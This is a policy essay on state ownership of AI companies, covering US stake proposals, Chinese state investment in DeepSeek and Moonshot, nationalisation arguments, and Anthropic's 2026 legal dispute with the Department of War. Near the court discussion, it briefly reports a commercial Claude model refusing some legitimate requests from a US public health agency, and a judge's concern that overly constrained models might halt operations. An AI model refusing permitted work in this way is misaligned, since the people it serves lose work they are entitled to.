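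*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, is the most useful study for the American debate. It found that when a sovereign wealth fund bought into a listed company, the share price rose less than when a comparable private investor did. The company's sales growth and return on assets then declined over the next three years. The share-price discount was larger when the fund took a seat on the board. This fits the idea that political influence harms companies, and it counts against the Sanders bill much more than against a non-voting stake.

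Together, the studies suggest that partial state ownership often does some harm, though much less than R Street claims. None of them covers companies that grow as fast as AI laboratories, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Taxes, passive shares and shares at market price

A tax on profits can raise as much money as non-voting shares. A company that earns $100 before tax now pays $21 to the federal government and has $79 left for its owners. The 5% stake Altman offered would be worth about $4 of that. Raising the tax rate on AI companies from 21% to 25% would bring in as much, and that increase seems quite ordinary. Sanders's bill would take half the stock, which is like raising the rate to 60.5% and seems very large.

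Shares have two advantages over a profits tax. A company can reduce its tax for years by shifting taxable profits abroad or using past losses, but neither tactic reduces the fund's percentage of its stock. The fund could also sell some shares while the company was still making losses. However, a tax is easier to adjust and automatically covers successful new companies.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centres use, and others have proposed taxing the tokens that models process. Such taxes would raise money immediately, because companies would owe them even if they made no profit. But they may raise less than people hope. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, would raise about $83 million a year at full power, or 24 cents per US resident.

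The government could also buy shares at the market price. That would be lawful and fair to existing owners, but the public would get nothing for free. Borrowing $42.6 billion at 4.5% to buy 5% of OpenAI would cost $1.9 billion a year in interest, or $5.64 per resident, nearly all of the $6 payment. Taxpayers would gain only if the shares rose by more than the interest cost, and they could lose a great deal.

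| Option | Cost to the public | When money arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% gift without votes | None | When firms pay dividends or the fund sells shares | Very small payments |
| Half the stock, with votes | Lawsuits and lost investment | When firms pay dividends | Strong conflict with regulation |
| Higher tax on profits | Some lost investment | When firms make taxable profits | Firms can delay or shift profits |
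| Tax on data-centre energy | Higher prices for AI users | Immediately | Hits firms that are losing money |
| Shares at market price | The full price | When the shares rise | Taxpayers can lose money |

Congress would do better to raise money through a profits tax and control the firms through ordinary law. If the laboratories still want to give away 5%, the public has little reason to refuse, provided the shares come without votes. Kalash sensibly proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, away from the agencies that regulate or buy AI, and that the firms get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or bankruptcy. The fund should also be free to sell the shares, so that the payments people receive do not depend on a few AI companies for decades.

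Kalash would also let governments ask for shares in return for public support. India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam because public money helped develop its models, which is a reasonable exchange. A fair exchange would be harder to arrange with the leading American laboratories, because they have plenty of private money and mainly need official permission to release and export their models. If Washington accepted shares in return for that permission, companies would be paying their regulator for approval.

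## What does China gain from state shares in its AI firms?

Since June 2026, Chinese state investors have put nearly 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) into DeepSeek for roughly 5% of the company, about the same share that Sam Altman offered the US government in OpenAI. Hardly any of those shares give the state a vote. The government also had ample power over DeepSeek before the purchase, so a wish for control does not explain it very well.

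### How state money reaches AI companies

The central government invests through national funds. The best known is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which has financed chipmakers since 2014. Its third phase supplied the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) that started a separate national AI fund in early 2025, as the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains in The Wire China.

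Provinces and cities run many more funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,863 national and local government venture funds, which invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. About 23% of that, or $210 billion, went to AI firms, defined broadly enough to include 1.4 million companies. In a typical fund, a government agency makes the decisions and can veto any investment, while state-owned companies and banks supply part of the money. Almost three-quarters of the money goes to other funds first, so a city's money may pass through several funds before it reaches a start-up.

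State-owned companies also buy shares themselves. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, raised money in 2026 from the telecoms company China Mobile, a Beijing city AI fund and a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). Moonshot's other investors were mostly private, including the venture arm of the food delivery company Meituan, which led the round, and Alibaba and Tencent, which were already shareholders.

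Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026). They still invest much less often than venture capital firms, which took part in more than 1,200 deals that year. Government-linked investors are most active in chips.

### Special shares in internet platforms

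Some much smaller holdings give the state far more control. Since about 2020, companies linked to China's internet regulator have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of several internet platforms. Officials call these "special management shares", and they work as golden shares.

Weibo, a social network similar to X, disclosed in filings for American investors that a state-backed company paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) in 2020 for 1% of an important Weibo subsidiary. The stake allowed the buyer to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

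ByteDance, which created TikTok, made a similar deal in 2021. A state investor took 1% of the Beijing subsidiary that holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese apps, along with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The state got no shares in the parent company. ByteDance has since become one of China's largest AI developers, but the deal came before its chatbot and was aimed at news and video.

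### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company with profits from his hedge fund and refused outside money until 2026. In May many reports said that the Big Fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) even said that the investment had come from the Chinese government.

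Most of the money in DeepSeek's funding round, which closed in June, was private. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, The Information reported. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The national AI fund invested about 980 million, or 2% of the total, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郭, 2026).

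Tencent, CATL and the other private investors hold their DeepSeek stakes through a partnership that owns 8.52% of the company, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). They are limited partners, who supply money, while the general partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99% of the general partner, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). Tencent holds a third of the partnership, so it has a claim on about 2.8% of DeepSeek's value but no vote. The partners reportedly agreed not to sell for five years.

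The national AI fund was the exception. It received 0.28% of DeepSeek directly, reportedly with votes.

In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). State investors supplied 27% of the money, according to figures from The Information reported in 毕's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). These investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the brokerage Citic Securities. The money went into a second partnership on the same terms, which again gave investors no votes.

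The national AI fund invested another billion yuan, probably by buying shares directly again. The new partnership's 17.265% stake does not include all the shares DeepSeek issued. The rest amount to about 0.16% of the company, worth almost exactly a billion yuan at the new valuation.

| Holder after the second round | Share of DeepSeek | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly and through his companies | About 67.4% | Liang |
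| Second-round partnership | 17.3% | Liang, through the general partner |
| First-round partnership | About 7.0% | Liang, through the general partner |
| National AI fund | About 0.4% | The fund |
| Everyone else | About 7.9% | Not public |

The figure for Liang's own stake comes from IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). If that figure excludes the partnerships' shares, as the table assumes, he controls about 92% of the votes. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the charter, so Liang can pass them alone. The national fund cannot block anything unless an unpublished contract gives it a veto.

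Liang also set the terms. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that investors who asked for concessions were mostly told the terms were not negotiable. One state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. The national AI fund may have had a similar rule, so its direct shares are weak evidence that it wanted influence over the company.

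### Does DeepSeek need the state's money?

DeepSeek could have managed without state money. It first planned to raise 50 billion yuan in its second round and doubled the target after overwhelming demand, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Private investors alone supplied about 77 billion yuan, more than the original target.

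Still, Chinese developers have much less capital than American ones. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two rounds, roughly a third of what Anthropic raised in May 2026 alone. A less famous developer may find state money harder to replace, especially if the investor offers more than money. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that China Mobile could give Moonshot steadier access to computing power and hundreds of millions of potential users.

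The state may also make a good profit. Its first-round shares in DeepSeek had gained about 45% on paper by October. But the whole state holding is worth only about 21 yuan ($3) for each of China's 1.4 billion people, so it would do little to share AI's wealth.

### Keeping foreigners out

Beijing can stop foreigners from buying its AI firms without owning shares in them. It made Meta give up Manus even though it owned no part of Manus. In April 2026 the state planning agency also told Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, another model developer, to get government clearance before accepting American capital, according to Lazarus. The United States had restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025.

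State investment reduces the burden of this policy on the companies by replacing some of the foreign money they can no longer take. The amount to replace is fairly small. By Tng and George's count, deals with foreign participants made up 9% to 10% of Chinese AI investment by value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, and 7.1% in 2025.

### Political control

DeepSeek had to follow Chinese content rules even before the state bought shares in it, though TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* warned in May that a state-backed lead investor might expect the company to follow such rules and favour domestic customers. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to keep to official limits on content, and many must pass a security assessment. DeepSeek's chatbot was refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown in January 2025, some 17 months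 before the state bought its first shares.

A special share with a board seat would give the state earlier warning of DeepSeek's plans, but the reported ownership records include no such arrangement. Any Chinese founder will surely listen to the state when it is a shareholder, however few votes it has, but would listen to it as a regulator even if it held no shares.

### Pairing models with Chinese chips

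Zhang compares the Chinese state to a company that runs a large digital platform and invests in the businesses that use it. Alibaba does this when it invests in AI start-ups partly with credits for its own cloud. On this view, the national AI fund bought into DeepSeek so that DeepSeek's models would work better with Chinese hardware. If DeepSeek designs its open models to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, developers around the world have a reason to buy those chips.

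Some of the evidence fits. The AI fund's money came from a chip fund, and the second round brought in the memory-chip maker CXMT and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC. DeepSeek has also adapted its V4 models to run on Ascend chips.

However, DeepSeek launched V4 in April, two months before the state owned any shares. American export controls had already given it a strong reason to work with Huawei. According to 杨, DeepSeek itself wanted investors whose businesses fitted with its own, so bringing in the chipmakers may have been its idea. It raised so much in October partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising, according to 毕, so it evidently still means to use them.

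Zhang's theory best fits the state's choice of companies to invest in, but nothing yet shows that the shares changed DeepSeek's choice of chips. If DeepSeek trained its next large model entirely on Chinese chips while it could still get Nvidia's, that would be better evidence of their influence.

### Has DeepSeek changed since June?

In May TNW asked whether DeepSeek would keep publishing its model weights and technical reports as freely once it had a state shareholder. Coverage of the second round mentions no cutback in these releases. If Zhang is right, Beijing has good reason to want them to continue, since closed models would do less to spread the use of Chinese chips.

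The visible changes at DeepSeek are commercial. After the first round, it began hiring heavily for work on AI agents, search and industry-specific data. It appointed its first chief financial officer in September. It has also reportedly hired Citic Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare a Shanghai listing in 2027, although Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list.

This is slightly at odds with what Liang told investors in May. According to Jiang's source, he said that DeepSeek wanted only to make its models more intelligent. Private shareholders want a return at least as much as the state does, so we can learn little about state influence from the listing plan. The listing may also threaten open releases more than state influence does, because public shareholders could ask why the company gives away its best product.

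### Do companies with state money do better?

Beraja and colleagues compared how many software products were developed by AI firms backed by government funds and by firms backed by private funds. The government funds chose firms with fewer products at the start. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, those firms then increased their output by about 500% by 2023, growing faster than the privately backed firms. The privately backed firms still produced more in total.

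Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 has grown by 500%, while one that goes from 10 to 40 has grown by only 300% but added three times as many products. The researchers allowed for earlier differences between state-backed firms and others, and the state-backed firms still did better. The money may have helped, or officials may have backed firms they knew were about to win government contracts.

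Private investors often follow the state. Of the 4,115 AI firms with both government and private funding, 71% got government money first. This order alone is weak evidence that the state influences private investors, since government funds may simply invest earlier in a firm's life. But private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the government money came through another fund, which suggests that they pay attention to the state's choice. This may be sensible, because official favour matters so much to businesses in China.

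None of this evidence shows that the $912 billion was well spent, and Stanford SCCEI calls the return unclear. Zhang, who defends the newer approach, accepts that the earlier chip funds suffered from waste and corruption. A count of software products is a poor measure of a frontier developer, which may release only a few models a year. DeepSeek, for example, would score badly on it, yet it became China's best-known AI laboratory without any reported money from a state fund.

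### What outsiders cannot see

Chinese company records list shareholders and their stakes but not the private agreements between them, so a veto or a promise to buy Chinese chips could exist without appearing there. DeepSeek has not confirmed how much it raised, so the reported amounts come from leaks, and even its investors received little information about the company, according to 杨.

Commercial databases are not always reliable either. Tng and George's list of the largest Chinese AI deals includes a $700 million investment in DeepSeek in August 2025, but by other accounts the company had no outside investors at the time. Their count of government-linked deals comes from the same database, so the steep rise since 2018 is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

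Informal pressure leaves even less of a record. If an official telephoned Liang and asked him to delay a model, the shareholder register would not change, whether or not the state had bought shares.

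## Should a government ever take over a frontier laboratory?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would run its own project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, that a start-up could not keep the technology from Chinese spies or decide responsibly how to use it. He expected the leading laboratories to join more or less voluntarily and their researchers to end up in secure government buildings. His model was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, though he thought the companies might legally remain contractors.

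The US government has announced no such project, and his deadline has not passed. People still raise his reasons, and others he cared about less, whenever they discuss nationalising a laboratory.

### Four arguments for a takeover

Aschenbrenner worried most about theft, because a frontier model could do great harm in hostile hands. The companies now partly accept this danger. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at hacking, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this decision conceded the main premise behind state control. The case for state control to prevent theft also assumes that a government would guard a model better than a company would. That is plausible but not certain, since America's National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016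 and 2017. The case also wrongly assumes that the state must own a laboratory to protect it. Lockheed Martin, a private company, builds stealth aircraft under strict government security rules.

Another argument for a takeover is that competition makes laboratories careless. A company that fears being overtaken has a reason to test less and release sooner, whereas a government that owned the laboratories could delay each release until the model was safe. But it would have to own all of them, because taking over OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic, Google and xAI racing each other. It would also have to be willing to wait, and Aschenbrenner's project was meant to beat China, which would give the government its own reason to hurry. A law requiring the same tests of every developer would slow them all equally, without the government buying anything.

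The democratic argument for state ownership is harder to answer. If a few AI systems are going to affect wars, jobs and public debate, people should be able to vote out whoever controls them, and they cannot vote out a company's board. But state ownership would give control mainly to the president, whom voters judge on many issues at once. Congress could supervise a state-owned laboratory, but it can also regulate private ones.

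Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because their models lose most of their value within months, perform much like each other and compete with free Chinese ones. They propose that, if investors give up on the companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public water or electricity supply. The new agencies could publish their models, refuse advertising and train only on licensed data.

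This argument's own premises weaken it. If the best models are nearly interchangeable and free ones are only months behind, a failed company's customers could switch and the public would lose little. A rescue makes sense only if the company supplies something nobody else can. Creditors could also sell the failed company's models and equipment to Google or Microsoft, which would keep the service running but leave fewer competitors.

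Anthropic's successful stock-market listing in November shows that investors have not rejected the company so far. OpenAI still relies on private funding and is losing money, so a government takeover could become a practical question there first.

### Would a state laboratory be safer?

A government laboratory would not need to please investors, so it could delay a release or use half its computers for safety research. But its managers would still face pressure from a minister or president to produce results, and the people responsible for checking their work might answer to the same official.

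From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it usually put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. A government that took over an AI laboratory could separate the two roles from the start, but the regulator would need enough independence to stop a project that the president wanted.

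Outsiders would also see less if the government owned a laboratory. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that led to the June 2026 access ban, and Amazon could report it to the government. If the government had owned Fable, officials might have classified the flaw. Customers can sue a company more easily than a government, and rival laboratories now have a commercial reason to expose each other's mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute has the advantage of having no frontier models of its own to defend.

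### Power at home and rivalry abroad

A private laboratory can refuse a government's request, though this protects the public only a little if other companies agree to it. In a state laboratory, only the employees would be left to object. A government that controlled the best AI and the police could watch its critics far more cheaply than any government has before. It could also change what a widely used chatbot tells people about an election. Schneier and Sanders want a government laboratory that answers to the public, but control of it would pass to whoever won the next election.

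A takeover might also make China move faster. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will treat closer ties between Washington and the laboratories as proof that American AI is a national security project, and will respond by pulling its own companies closer. According to the Review, Beijing would probably not seize them, because Chinese officials know that a takeover could drive away the researchers they need.

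State ownership might make a later agreement easier, because two governments that controlled all their laboratories could promise to limit them. Nuclear weapons are an uncomfortable precedent, because the Soviet and American governments controlled their own programmes but signed treaties only after building tens of thousands of warheads. Governments can also start talks without owning laboratories. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested an American-led body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member.

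### What American law allows

Discussion of a forced takeover usually begins with the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders, and lets the government lend and buy to expand production. According to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, past governments have used the act to increase the supply of steel, titanium and medical equipment. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests.

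The original Act also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in the 1950s. The Act could therefore give the Pentagon priority access to an AI model, but not ownership of it. Nobody knows whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests. The company could reply that it sells no such product, and jhallard notes that lawyers were unsure whether the government could compel companies to make products they did not already sell, even ventilators.

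A president who seized a laboratory without authorization from Congress would probably lose in court. Harry Truman took over most of the steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had needed that authorization.

Congress could pass a law to take over a laboratory, but the Constitution would require the government to pay for it, normally at the market price. OpenAI's March valuation and Anthropic's May valuation add up to about $1.8 trillion, or $5,300 for each American. If the government borrowed that at 4.5%, it would pay about $82 billion a year in interest. Schneier and Sanders put Congress's annual spending on all research and development at $200 billion, so the interest would equal about two-fifths of it.

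A failing company would cost much less to take over. The government took most of the insurer AIG in 2008 in exchange for a rescue loan. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan.

Congress is not close to nationalising a frontier laboratory. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

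### The Department of War and Anthropic

The government came closest to using these powers in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had also cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

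Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The department replied that the armed forces decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Both positions are reasonable, because neither side is obliged to make a deal if the company considers a use unsafe or the armed forces dislike the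 conditions.

The department could have bought from another company, but it threatened Anthropic instead. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

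Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The department did not invoke the Defense Production Act. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

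Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three actions. The government had also backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude once the department had installed it. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reported.

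The appeals court in Washington was much more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges to manage military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

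Katsas's concern makes sense for refusals that a developer trains into a model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from America's public health agency until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The concern makes less sense for the two limits in dispute, which could not shut anything down. Anthropic's lawyer also argued at the May hearing that the department could decline to buy a model that did not suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

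On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A defence bill in Congress would stop the department from designating an American company merely for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

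If both rulings stand, the department and its contractors cannot use Claude for defence work, but other agencies can use it, and so can contractors in the rest of their business. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth punished Anthropic within days and has kept up part of the punishment for nine months, but he never got Claude on his terms.

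### The first day of a takeover

Suppose that Congress passed a law to buy Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion.

| Asset | What the state would hold on the first day | What could reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The files, and the power to decide who uses them | Rivals' new models, within months |
| Chips | Mainly contracts for computing capacity, much of it from Amazon and Google | About $800 billion of spending commitments |
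| Cash | At least $131 billion, the October figure | Those same commitments |
| Customers | Contracts with businesses around the world | Foreign customers who distrust a US government supplier |
| Staff | Employment contracts | Resignations |

A government that took over a frontier laboratory would own the model weights outright and could copy them to a military network the same day. It would own far less of the hardware the laboratory uses. To run computing as a public utility, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, it would also have to buy data centres from some of the world's richest companies.

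Staff could leave at once, since American law does not allow the government to force them to work and California does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. They could not legally take files or trade secrets, but they would keep their judgement about which experiments are worth trying. Jhallard says the field has no reliable recipe, and that a training run can fail for reasons only a few people know how to find. His example is Meta, which offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars but, in his view, had still not rejoined the leading laboratories.

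Paying full compensation makes employees more likely to leave after a government takeover. Many own shares, so the government would hand them a large sum and remove their main financial reason to stay. They might also leave together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days.

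High salaries could solve part of the problem. Paying 500 essential people $5 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the purchase price. Schneier and Sanders reject such salaries and would pay staff at civil service rates, letting anyone dissatisfied leave. That is fair to taxpayers, but they also consider the companies' talented staff a large part of what makes the companies worth saving. A private contractor could run the laboratory and pay more, as Honeywell's subsidiary does at Sandia. But jhallard points out that many leading researchers are already rich and care more about the purpose of their work.

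Suppose the other leading laboratories each release a new model every four months, and the nationalised one slows to one every eight months. After two years, its rivals will each have released six models and it will have released three, which leaves it about a year behind. If the purpose of the takeover was cyber defence, that delay could defeat it.

Jhallard's essay traces this decline through an invented story, so it is an informed guess. In the story, investors stay calm after a first quarrel over contract terms and lose confidence only after the government has forced the laboratory to retrain a model and senior researchers have left. The real dispute never reached that stage. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, while part of the government's ban was in force, but Hegseth had not touched the company's weights or told its researchers what to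 build, both of which a takeover would involve. In a war or an obvious emergency, more researchers might stay, as scientists did on the Manhattan Project.

### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation avoids most of these drawbacks, because the owners keep the company while state control grows. The government uses whichever powers are enough for its purpose. It might inspect laboratories, approve large training runs, restrict whom they sell to or put officials on their boards. People who use the term are mostly predicting what the US government will do, not recommending it.

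The Cairo Review expects government control to grow in stages. The government would first learn what the laboratories are doing, through reports and tests. It would then require its approval for some training or releases, and later bring the companies into classified work and decide who gets scarce chips and power. A full takeover would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The likely triggers include a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

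The US government has begun the early stages. A June 2026 executive order rejected compulsory licences but invited developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. This access is officially voluntary, but some AI executives reportedly now think the government expects it.

| Aim | What soft nationalisation can do | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent theft and misuse | Security rules, inspections and staff vetting | Direct command of the staff and systems |
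| End unsafe competition | The same tests and waiting periods for everyone | The power to merge rival projects |
| Democratic control | Laws on what companies may build and sell | A say in everyday research decisions |
| Rescue a vital firm | Loans and guaranteed purchases | Continued service if no private owner will provide it |

Soft nationalisation offers most of the benefit of a takeover in dealing with theft and unsafe competition, at a small fraction of the cost, because the companies go on paying for the computers. It also gives fewer researchers a reason to leave. It can still stop a dangerous model, as the government showed in June when it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 without buying any shares.

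Private pressure is less satisfactory than ownership for democratic control, because a government that owns a laboratory at least has to answer for it, while one that applies pressure privately can blame the company. The June order came in an unpublished letter that gave no public reasons, and the Cairo Review describes officials, cloud companies and laboratories improvising the decision. Congress could fix much of this by specifying in law who may delay a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal.

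Full ownership is therefore worth considering only in unusual cases, such as a major war or the collapse of a firm that provides a vital service and has no acceptable buyer. In either case, the law should specify when the government must sell the firm.

### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests another way to involve the state, in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with private companies. According to the paper, such a project would probably be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one controlled by a single government or large company.

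The partnership would keep the companies' managers and pay levels, so it should lose fewer employees than a takeover. Several governments could restrain each other if the smaller members had real votes on what to train and release. But China would probably see an alliance as an even larger threat than an American project.

Allies would also need protection from their leading partner. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bomb under an agreement that promised continued cooperation, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. An AI treaty could guard against this by letting each member keep a working copy of the model on its own territory, but each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal it.
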